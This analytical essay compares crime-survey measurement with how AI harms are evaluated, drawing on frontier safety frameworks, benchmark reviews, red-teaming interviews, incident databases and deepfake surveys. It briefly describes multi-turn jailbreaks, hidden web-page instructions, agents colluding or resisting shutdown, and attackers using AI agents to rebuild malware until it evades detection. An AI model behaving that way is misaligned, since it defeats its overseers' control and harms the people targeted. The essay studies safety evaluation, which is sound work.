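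Case records can also overstate the share of domestic violence. In the half of the 2024 NCVS that used the old questionnaire, victims said the police knew of 65 percent of domestic violence and 51 percent of violence by strangers. A year earlier the figures were nearly equal, at 48 and 45 percent. A woman who hides her husband's violence from an interviewer has probably hidden it from the police too, so the domestic violence percentages may be too high. Still, the figures don't support a general rule that official records overstate the share of violence by strangers. Which victims are missing from a record depends on who keeps it and what a victim risks or gains by coming forward.

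### When the higher estimate is wrong

The survey that finds the most violence is not necessarily the most accurate, even though almost every correction so far has raised the count. When an event is rare, a small rate of false reports can outweigh a large rate of concealment, because nearly everybody is a non-victim. Suppose 2 women in 1,000 were raped in the past year. If 1 percent of the other 998 mistakenly say yes, because they misunderstood the question or misremembered the date, the survey counts about 12 victims, six times the true number. If both real victims say no, the survey misses only two.

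The National Research Council describes a classic 1964 study of telescoping, in which homeowners who were asked about repairs in the past month included earlier ones. A previous interview helps prevent this error because the interviewer can ask only about what has happened since. The NCVS can do this because it returns to each address every six months, but a survey that contacts each person only once cannot.

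The Bureau also checks what people disclose in the NCVS. After the opening questions, interviewers fill in a detailed report on each incident, and the Bureau uses the details to decide whether it was a crime and, if so, what type. In the field test that Truman and Brotsos describe, the version of the new questionnaire that the Bureau later adopted led to a higher proportion of incidents being correctly classified as crimes. This supports the new questionnaire better than the higher rates do, because many mistaken reports would have lowered that proportion.

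The sharpest disagreement concerns the National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey (NISVS), a public-health survey whose estimates are far higher than those of the NCVS and other sources. The panel wrote in a footnote that it was "somewhat discomfited" by the difference, and called for a rigorous study of the survey's errors. It had not examined the NISVS closely enough to say that the figures were wrong, and it did not endorse the NCVS or any other source as the standard.

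Defenders of the NISVS argue that it measures something different from the NCVS. PreventConnect, in *Comparing National Data Sources* (2021), grants that the NCVS gives more frequent figures on violence as a crime, but argues that the NISVS gives a fuller picture of violence as survivors experience it. The National Research Council similarly distinguishes criminal justice surveys, which count separate criminal events, from public-health surveys, which treat victimization as a condition that lasts over time and may not be criminal. On that view, a public-health survey may count a woman whose partner pressures her into sex for years, even if a criminal justice survey would record no crime.

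This defence explains why the two surveys should disagree, but not why they disagree by so much. The gap could include real violence that a crime survey misses, conduct outside the legal definition, and error in either survey. To separate these, researchers would need to give comparable groups the same definitions and reference period, change one feature at a time, and follow up with the people who answer yes.

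## Which harms AI evaluation suites test, and why

The comparison with crime surveys assumes that AI developers test mainly for the misuse that makes headlines. In a *frontier safety framework*, a developer states which severe risks it tracks and what it will do when a model becomes able to cause them. These frameworks come fairly close to fitting the assumption, but developers' system cards do not.

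### The risks that can hold up a release

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns part of the AI Act into concrete commitments. It addresses "systemic risks", meaning severe threats on the scale of the whole EU. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) lists four of them: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

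OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The table compares both with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Framework | Severe risks covered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, own approach | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
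| OpenAI, legal obligations | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned AI |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in fields such as AI and weapons development |

These risks could all lead to catastrophe, whether or not anyone intends it. "Well-known misuse" doesn't quite describe them, because an AI system could escape its developer's control without anyone misusing it.

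The definitions also favour harm that happens all at once. OpenAI's legal framework counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". If a chatbot's bad financial advice cost two million people $1,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for the company's own framework: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Emotional dependence that builds over months would be hard to fit under the last criterion, however many people it affected.

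The scope of these frameworks matters because they guide release decisions. Under Google DeepMind's rules, deploying a model is an acceptable risk if it reaches none of the listed capability levels. How the model talks to a suicidal teenager does not affect that decision. However, Google DeepMind says other Google practices deal with other risks, and Anthropic similarly points to its usage policy and its societal impacts research.

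### What else developers test

System cards cover a much wider range of harms, so it is false that Anthropic and OpenAI test only for well-known misuse. Besides the tests of mental health and political bias in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on child safety and updated a set of long conversations about tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI tests how its models handle self-harm and how they treat users under 18.

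The results have different consequences, though. One day after OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, it announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Claude Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic also saw room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, and left further work to the training of future models.

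That may well have been a proportionate response. But a business that builds its own product on the model does not automatically get the claude.ai instructions, and Fable 5.1's failure rates with and without them show how much difference they can make. With a narrow framework and a broad system card, a developer can measure a common harm, publish a worse result and release the model anyway.

### What developers publish about social harms

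*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the industry than two companies' system cards do. It examines 186 reports that developers released with their models between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025, and scores each on seven dimensions of social impact. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to make sense of the results. The averages below are calculated from the paper's quarterly figures.

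| Dimension | All 186 models | 2022 (17 models) | 2025, to September (47 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Environmental costs | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Financial costs | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Privacy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

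The average report scores below the level of a vague mention on every dimension. Environmental reporting fell sharply after 2022. The trend in bias reporting is less clear. Its quarterly average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, when only 11 models came out.

Reuel and colleagues also collected 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outside researchers. They report an average score of 2.64 for third-party evaluations and 0.77 for developers' own. The real gap is probably smaller, because they found the outside studies by searching for each dimension by name, so a study of bias was included because it measured bias. The third-party average could hardly be as high as 2.64 if that study also scored zero on the six dimensions it did not cover, whereas developers' zeros do count. The 0.77 figure is also puzzling. It equals the average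 for academic developers, the highest of any sector, while companies averaged 0.56 and the 186 release reports together averaged about 0.56.

The scores measure what developers publish, so a company that tests for privacy leaks but doesn't publish the results gets a zero. The scores also exclude weapons and hacking. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but left these out because they dealt with subjects like biosecurity. The low scores therefore show that developers publish little about social risks, but not that attention to catastrophic risks has displaced attention to social ones.

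### What the public benchmarks contain

A *benchmark* is a standard set of questions or tasks used to compare models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), the broadest review, sorts 210 safety benchmarks by how much researchers already knew about the risk. For 170 of them (81 percent), researchers had decided in advance both what could go wrong and what would trigger it, as with a fixed list of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 searched for new ways of producing a familiar failure. Five covered problems that other researchers had documented but safety testers seldom tested for, such as harm that falls more heavily on vulnerable groups. Only two could reveal a problem that nobody had anticipated.

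The 81 percent figure covers benchmarks that test for any predefined known risk, not just headline risks. A test that fills in "The [nationality] man is..." and looks for stereotypes also counts. The figure shows that most benchmarks can find only the failures their designers thought of.

How benchmarks add up results is a separate problem. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks mainly or solely report the share of cases a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. A pass-or-fail score can count working instructions for a poison and a crude joke as one failure each. Only 72 benchmarks document their own gaps in coverage, so readers usually have to infer the scope from the questions.

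Tests of AI agents differ considerably from what the assumption about misuse would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classified 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 by the source of the pressure to behave unsafely.

| Source of the pressure | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's surroundings | 13 | A web page contains hidden instructions |
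| Other agents | 9 | Several agents collude |
| The task itself | 8 | The agent can hit its target only by breaking a rule |
| The agent's own tendencies | 6 | The agent resists being shut down |
| The user | 4 | The user asks for help with fraud |

Only one in ten benchmarks centres on a user who asks for something harmful. In 14 of the 40, the pressure comes from the task or from the agent itself, so the test needs no attacker. A few benchmarks could fit in another category, but moving them would not change the overall pattern.

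Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found that the safest models differed from one benchmark to the next. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which unrelated rankings could easily produce (p = 0.94). Four benchmarks are too few to settle whether models that are safer on one harm tend to be safer on others, but the results give no evidence that a narrow suite can show which model is safer overall.

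### A collection with almost no weapons questions

Prandi and colleagues found the reverse of what the developers' frameworks suggest. They compared six widely used or recent benchmarks, 194,955 questions in all, with the EU Code of Practice's list of 13 model capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine "propensities", or tendencies, such as making things up.

The collection had too many questions to label by hand, so experts labelled a sample of 597, and Prandi and colleagues tested three AI models against those labels. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

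Some 104,640 questions touched on models' tendency to make things up, and 56,249 touched on discriminatory bias. There were 31 questions on offensive hacking and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

The model's good agreement with the experts is weak evidence that the smallest counts are accurate. If 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN weapons, a proportional sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 such questions on average, so the experts' labels can hardly show whether the model recognises them. Still, the model would have had to miss thousands of these questions to change the overall result.

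A bigger reservation is the choice of benchmarks. Four of the six test general knowledge or reasoning, one tests bias and one tests truthfulness. Prandi and colleagues found in their survey of developers' documents that both OpenAI and Anthropic use SecureBio, a specialist biology test, but they did not include it in the collection. They also left out the expert attacks and simulated break-ins that developers rely on for these risks, and they say that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own". Their result describes general public benchmarks fairly, but it is a poor description of what a leading developer does before release.

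The large numbers can also be misleading. More than four-fifths of the questions that test whether models make things up come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions. A wrong answer to a chemistry question therefore counts as evidence that the model tends to invent facts, although the error may only reflect a lack of chemistry knowledge.

### What looks neglected depends on the list

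The reviews disagree about which harms researchers neglect because they looked at different tests and compared them with different reference lists.

| Review | What it examined | Reference list | Best covered | Least covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | 186 developers' reports | Seven social impacts | Sensitive content | Labellers' and moderators' working conditions |
| Prandi and colleagues | Six public benchmarks | Characteristics in the EU Code | Making things up | Evading oversight, self-replication, AI research |
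| Li and colleagues | 40 agent benchmarks | Ten risks from agents | Tool misuse, privacy, memory and multi-agent risks | Robustness |

Li and colleagues rate coverage of privacy as high, while Reuel and colleagues find it close to absent. They can both be right, because academic researchers have built many tests of whether an agent leaks private data, but developers seldom publish anything about privacy when they release a model.

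Regrouping the questions in an evaluation collection can change how well it appears to cover a harm as much as adding or removing questions can. Prandi and colleagues report that 88.2 percent of their questions bear on harmful manipulation, but they count questions about bias, invented facts and several other characteristics as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The smaller figure seems the better guide, since answering a history question incorrectly, for example, is not manipulation.

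Counting questions is also a crude way to measure effort. The outside testers who spent 74 hours trying to get cyberattacks out of Fable 5.1 may have learned more about that risk than they would have from a thousand multiple-choice questions. None of these reviews weights its categories by how much harm each one causes in the world, so they can show that a category has few tests, but not that more tests would have revealed a lot of harm.

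### Why the scope narrows

Severity is the most defensible reason for a narrow framework. OpenAI prioritizes biological threats over other weapons because they could do more damage, and a company with limited time could reasonably start there. But severity doesn't explain every harm on the lists, and interviews with people who do this work point to several less principled reasons.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse data for *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about public datasets than about the large developers' own teams. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. Neither group is large enough to show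 how common each motive is.

Publicity has some influence on which harms are tested. One red teamer took up the subject after seeing Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another filled a dataset mostly with requests for illegal advice because these seemed "most important and most straightforward", and included fewer requests for fake news about celebrities.

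But publicity can't fully explain which harms get tested. AI propaganda has had plenty of attention, and OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It dropped persuasion from the current version. Its legal framework does include harmful manipulation, but without the detailed risk levels it sets for the other three categories. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it.

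Difficulty of measurement fits that history better. "Measurable" is one of OpenAI's five criteria, so a severe risk that nobody knows how to test is less likely to be listed. Nuclear weapons are about as well publicised and severe as a risk can be, yet OpenAI concentrates on biology and chemistry, partly because outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that, among social harms, sensitive content gets more attention because people know better how to measure it.

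Commercial incentives can lead developers to stop evaluating a harm they know how to measure. Developers reported their models' environmental impact in 2022 but have since mostly stopped. Reuel and colleagues argue that the earlier reports prove such reporting was feasible, so developers must have become less willing to do it. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies stay silent about it to avoid looking bad. Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. A third said companies focus on toxic language because they already manage it as a risk to their reputation, which they do less for bias and unequal performance. By one account, evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

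Regulation can widen the range of harms covered as well as narrow it. OpenAI included manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators, though not in its own. But lawmakers drew on the companies' early frameworks, and the companies now write new ones to comply with the laws, so a harm that the first frameworks left out can stay out without anyone deciding that it is unimportant.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when researchers reuse data. Ten of the 22 red teamers worked with existing datasets, and they often adopted the definitions of harm along with the questions. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy, but this shows only that the dataset is as complete as the taxonomy. Reuse makes sense because researchers can compare a new method fairly with an old one only if they use the same test on both, but it also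 passes omissions from one dataset to the next. Crime statisticians face the same trade-off whenever they change a questionnaire, because the new figures are no longer directly comparable with the old ones.

Researchers can avoid deciding on risk categories beforehand by starting from real conversations. One interviewee collected users' attempts to manipulate a chatbot, then sorted them into six kinds of risk. This method relies more on the researcher's judgement, and the collection still consisted only of attempts to manipulate the system.

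### The attacker everyone expects

Red teaming comes from military exercises and computer security, where one team plays the enemy. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that AI testers still think of a threat as a hostile person trying to break the system, which draws attention away from harms that arise in ordinary use. Twenty of their 22 interviewees treated the work as a search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The usual measure of success is the share of attacks that get through, which leaves out sincere questions that receive dangerous answers.

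Most of the interviewees also tested one message at a time. Only three worked with longer conversations, although one of them had found that a model that refuses a blunt request for bomb-making instructions may give them to someone who hides the purpose over several turns. All 22 had computer science backgrounds, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside the field. One wanted such help because people like him could not judge whether a recipe for poison gas was accurate.

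This picture of the attacker fits domestic violence poorly. Security engineers try to keep out someone who lacks the password, but a controlling husband may know his wife's password, pay for her phone and be sitting next to her when she uses it. He can get help from a chatbot without a jailbreak by asking how to share a phone's location with family members, or how to find out whether someone has deleted messages. These are ordinary questions that worried parents also ask, and a dataset of plainly criminal requests would not include them.

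A husband who uses an AI model to track his wife is the counterpart of the known perpetrator in a crime survey, and a test can miss him even when its scope includes him. A suite on tracking and surveillance, such as Anthropic's, is the natural place to cover this case, but whether it does depends on the scenarios. A stalker who asks for spyware reveals his intent in the first message, while a husband who says he is anxious about his wife's safety may not. The test also has to include harmless versions of the same request, because a model that refused everyone who asked about location sharing would fail parents who ask for good reasons.

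### Harm to the user, with no attacker

Even a complete list of attackers would not cover advice that harms the person who asked for it. None of the three reference lists compared above has a separate entry for this harm. The closest entries are invented facts and unreliability, but accurate advice can still be dangerous for a particular person.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. The answer recommends regular exercise and a moderate cut in calories, to no fewer than 1,200 a day. That advice is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

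To see how often this matters, Kempermann and colleagues used Reddit posts to write questions on eight health and financial themes, such as managing debt. They recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, for instance debt, illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the client. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile it was given.

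| Average safety score across the three models | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Rated for a generic user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Rated for a user of low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Rated for a user of medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Rated for a user of high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The answers were the same in every row. For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe".

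The problem shrank but did not disappear when Kempermann and colleagues added personal details to each question, as people do when they tell a chatbot about themselves. They added one, three or five details, chosen using either professionals' views of what mattered for safety or ordinary users' accounts of what they would mention. The two rankings largely agreed, sharing on average 4.5 of their top five details for health themes and 3.75 for financial ones. With the added details, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4, but remained about a point below the rating for a generic user.

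These numbers depend heavily on the model that rated the answers. Kempermann and colleagues did not check its scores against those of human experts, and they warn against relying on the exact values. They are somewhat reassured that the same pattern appeared for all three chatbots and both subjects. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because one model rated all the answers, and a profile full of misfortunes might lead it to mark any answer down. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and the anorexia example doesn't depend on the ratings. The study did not measure actual injuries, and its invented clients can't show how many real users are in their position.

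That last gap affects how to read a single safety score. Suppose 70 percent of the people who ask for financial advice have low vulnerability, 20 percent medium and 10 percent high. Their average score would be 5.2, better than the 4.8 for a generic user. An evaluation that ignored who was asking would slightly understate how safe the advice was on average, and would not show that it was unsafe for the one person in ten who is highly vulnerable.

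## Where AI harm appears outside the tests

Some evidence of AI's harm to real people comes from case records, such as incident databases and companies' threat reports. Surveys can also estimate how common a harm is, but only if they cover it. Fake sexual images of real people are one AI harm that researchers have surveyed repeatedly.

### Children in news reports and court filings

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. All three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports.

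For each incident, the researchers chose one harm to the individual child, one harm to the wider population and one "failure mode", meaning whatever most directly went wrong. Two of them coded each incident separately and then settled their disagreements. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failure modes, where 1 is perfect. By convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional.

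| Harm to the child | Incidents | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and identity | 475 | Sexualisation (316), sexual exploitation (131) |
| Psychological | 409 | Compulsive use (79), self-harm (69), worsening health (66) |
| Autonomy | 135 | Loss of rights or freedoms |
| Physical | 85 | Bodily injury |
| Privacy | 75 | Loss of privacy |
| Other | 40 | |
| Too little detail to classify | 112 | |

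The coders attributed 59 percent of incidents to the way people deployed, governed or relied on the system, 22 percent to misuse, and 15 percent to the model's own technical failures. The most common failure mode, with 398 incidents, was "violation of contextual norms", which covers systems introduced where they break expectations about age, supervision or consent. For example, Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

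If these proportions are roughly right, a suite limited to deliberate misuse would not cover most of the recorded harm to children. But the categories are hard to separate, and coders had particular trouble telling malicious use from merely improper use. Of the 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, they filed 100 under malicious use, 138 under contextual norms and 78 under breaches of rules or regulations. Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls on misuse alone would miss most of these incidents. That doesn't follow, because coders assigned each incident only one failure mode. An incident filed under a company's breach of the rules may also involve a user who meant harm.

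In one case from 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to make fake nudes from ordinary photos of female classmates and shared them in messaging groups. The coders recorded the harm as sexualisation caused by malicious use. The girls did not use the app, so no safeguard that responds to the user's age or state of mind could have protected them. A tester would have to check whether the app will make a fake nude from a photo of a real person at all.

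The other case concerns a 14-year-old who spent months in a relationship with a persona on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, before dying by suicide. Jiao and colleagues classify it under the failure mode "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". They point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. They don't claim that the chatbot caused the death, since their failure modes indicate only an association.

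This case also shows how much the totals depend on coding rules. The researchers code incidents by reported outcome, so they classify this one as loss of life, a physical harm, though elsewhere in the paper they list it among typical psychological cases. Under this rule, the 409 psychological incidents exclude any in which a child's distress ended in death.

Many of the incidents have little to do with chatbots. A weapons detector at a Baltimore-area school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed the student. A robotaxi failed to stop for a school bus. TikTok's recommendation system showed suicide-related videos to vulnerable teenagers. Evaluations of language models would not cover these. The incidents illustrate the claim in the paper's title but don't test it, because Jiao and colleagues did not record who built or deployed each system, so their data can't show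 how many incidents involved a model that had passed a safety benchmark.

Another of their findings, that harm to one child is frequently linked to harm across a population, is partly a product of the method. The scheme called for a population-level harm in every incident, and the coders found one for 1,329 of the 1,331. It left almost no way to record an incident that harmed one child and nobody else.

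The collection both overcounts and undercounts injured children. It includes events where harm was only a credible possibility, and one product can generate many entries. But it misses much of the dependence and subtle persuasion that build up privately, since these seldom produce an event that a journalist or a court can describe. The codebook has a category for anxiety, but no incident is filed under it. Jiao and colleagues warn that sexualisation tops the list because it surfaces in public reporting, not necessarily because it is more common than dependence. Their accounts of incidents came only from journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms, and none came from the children themselves.

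### Who gets hurt in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database covers adults as well as children. Its founders modelled it on the databases that airlines use to learn from crashes, but its editors have no investigators and depend on press reports. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) labelled the groups harmed in each of the 962 incidents that the database contained in March 2025.

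Users of the AI system were among those harmed in 35 percent of incidents, the public in 39 percent, and vulnerable people, such as children, the elderly or the poor, in 34 percent. These percentages overlap because one incident can harm several groups. Richards and colleagues define "the public" as people hurt during ordinary activities that they can't opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital, and they include scam victims. In about two-thirds of the incidents, no user was among the victims, so a test that checks only whether a reply is safe for the person who asked would overlook everyone who was harmed.

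The users in the database are a mixed group too. Of the incidents that harmed a user, 41 are Tesla crashes, or about one in eight. Many others involve social media companies and the posts their systems select.

In about 90 incidents (9.4 percent), the database names neither the developer nor the deployer of the AI system. Four-fifths of these involve deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. The Almendralejo incident is grouped with these cases, as if the responsible parties were unknown, even though the girls' classmates made the pictures. The database was built to trace faulty products, and its developer and deployer fields don't show whether victims knew the person who harmed them. Anyone comparing the database with a crime survey would have to go back to the news stories for that information.

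The number of entries on a subject also reflects how hard people looked for them. Most contributors submit only one report, but a handful have submitted hundreds each. The most active are current or former editors. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues suspect this focus comes from a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that he or she stops looking for more reports on an incident when new articles add nothing interesting or time runs out.

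The database accepts alleged harm and near misses, which can inflate its count. One entry concerns a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female students reportedly circulated in 2023. Some students and staff were said to have seen them in private chats, but the police had recovered no images. If the reports are true, the entry also undercounts the harm, because it records one incident however many girls were in the pictures.

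Companies could supply some of the information the press lacks, and since 2023 the editors have labelled statements from developers and deployers as responses. Only 5.8 percent of new incidents have a labelled response. Richards and colleagues found that 97 percent of these responses didn't meet the database's definition, which requires a direct acknowledgement from whoever was responsible. Many came from victims, legislators or other people.

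Richards and colleagues decline to generalize their percentages to all AI harm. Their findings also do not independently confirm the child study, because both drew on the same database. The Almendralejo case appears in both studies, so adding their counts of 962 and 1,331 would count some events twice.

### What a developer publishes about misuse

An AI company can see misuse that journalists cannot, because it happens in the company's own customers' accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs).

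A group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security software had detected its malware and to rebuild it until it was no longer detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also broke into a North African government agency and took more than 300,000 national identity records. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters breached a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Other cases involve fake dating apps designed to defraud users and systems for monitoring dissidents.

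Anthropic states that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. That selection is reasonable for a document meant to warn other developers and governments about new methods, but it means the share of cases in each area can't be used to infer the share of misuse. The perpetrators Anthropic lists are state-backed groups, criminals after money, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. A man who asks a chatbot how to read his wife's messages would have little chance of appearing, even if thousands of men did the same, because what he is doing is neither notable nor novel.

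Anthropic can publish a case only if someone misuses Claude rather than a rival model, Anthropic notices, and its staff recognise the purpose. Cases involving requests that look ordinary are the most likely to be missed. Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models in these cases, apart from one instance of distillation, and it says safeguards greatly reduce those models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain the result, but so might the number of people with access or undetected misuse.

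The cases cover only malicious use, so they leave out harm that occurs without a bad actor. They can also exaggerate AI's contribution. Criminals stole customer databases long before they had AI agents, so the 300,000 records are not all harm that AI added. Anthropic calls the difference AI made "uplift" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Estimating uplift requires judging what the same people would have managed without Claude.

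Collecting more cases does not solve these problems. Anthropic separately examined 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. If the company had doubled its detection rate during the year, bans would have risen even if misuse had stayed the same.

### Fake sexual images in ten countries

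In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed 16,693 adults about sexual deepfakes in the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea, Spain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Poland. YouGov ran the survey online in May and June 2023, with quotas for age, gender and region.

Overall, 2.2 percent of respondents said they had been victims of deepfake pornography since turning 18. Of all respondents, 1.2 percent said someone had created it of them, 1.3 percent said someone had posted or sent it, and 1.2 percent said someone had threatened to do so. Some people were in more than one group. The ten countries together have more than 500 million adults, so 2.2 percent would be at least 11 million people. Almost two years later, the AI Incident Database held 962 incidents of all kinds.

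Even so, the 2.2 percent leaves out a great deal because it counts only deepfake videos. Respondents first said whether anyone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. Those who said yes were then asked whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. A woman whose colleague had used an app to make a fake nude photograph of her would not be counted, because the photograph was not a video. The pictures from Almendralejo would have been excluded for the same reason, even if the victims had been adults.

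In the same survey, 8.0 percent of respondents answered the first question by saying that someone had created an altered sexual image of them, while 1.2 percent reported the creation of a deepfake video (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*). Some of the difference is ordinary photo editing without AI, and some people may not have known how the image was made. Taken at face value, the answers put the share of adults with an AI-made sexual image of themselves between 1.2 and 8.0 percent in mid-2023, so asking only about deepfake videos undercounted that share by a factor of at most 6.7.

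An earlier survey that used a broader definition produced a higher figure. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) describes a 2019 survey of 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, in which 14.1 percent had experienced the creation, distribution or threatened distribution of deepfake or digitally altered images of themselves. Much of the gap between this figure and the later 2.2 percent probably arises because the 2019 survey counted altered images of every kind and the later one counted only deepfake videos, though the countries and age ranges also differ. Comparing the two figures directly would make the problem appear to have shrunk by five-sixths in four years, just as image generators were becoming widely available.

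Wording aside, surveys also undercount victims because a person can appear in a fake image without ever finding out, whereas someone who has been assaulted nearly always knows it. Döring and Le (2026), in a guide to analysing online posts about deepfake pornography, quote someone who discovered that a boyfriend had been making it of friends and family. Unless somebody told those friends, they would truthfully answer no if a survey asked whether this had happened to them. Umbach and colleagues suspect that women are less likely than men to know that they are victims, for instance when men share pictures privately among themselves. The survey also leaves out the schoolgirls who feature prominently in the incident databases, because it covers only what happened to people after they turned 18.

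False reports could also inflate the figure, as in crime surveys, because the experience is so rare. If 1 percent of people who had never been victims ticked the wrong box, they would account for almost half of the 2.2 percent. YouGov screened out bots and people who rushed through the questions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Not every victim reports being harmed. The survey's questions about harm went to everyone who had experienced any form of *image-based sexual abuse*, which also includes secret filming, stolen pictures, and sharing or threatening to share real ones. Of these victims, who made up 22.6 percent of all respondents, 61.4 percent said their most significant experience had damaged some part of their lives, most often their mental health. Others said it hadn't bothered them, and some men found it funny or flattering. Overall prevalence was almost identical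 for women and men (22.3 and 22.7 percent), but women were 1.7 times as likely to report damage to their mental health, a difference that a count of victims would miss.

This may help explain why sources disagree about who the victims are. In the survey, 9.4 percent of men and 6.6 percent of women reported an altered sexual image of themselves. Döring and Le report that most people who post on social media as victims or bystanders are women. If people post about an experience mainly when it has hurt them, and this one hurts women more, posts would overrepresent women even if men were victims as often. The survey could equally undercount female victims, if many women don't know that the images exist.

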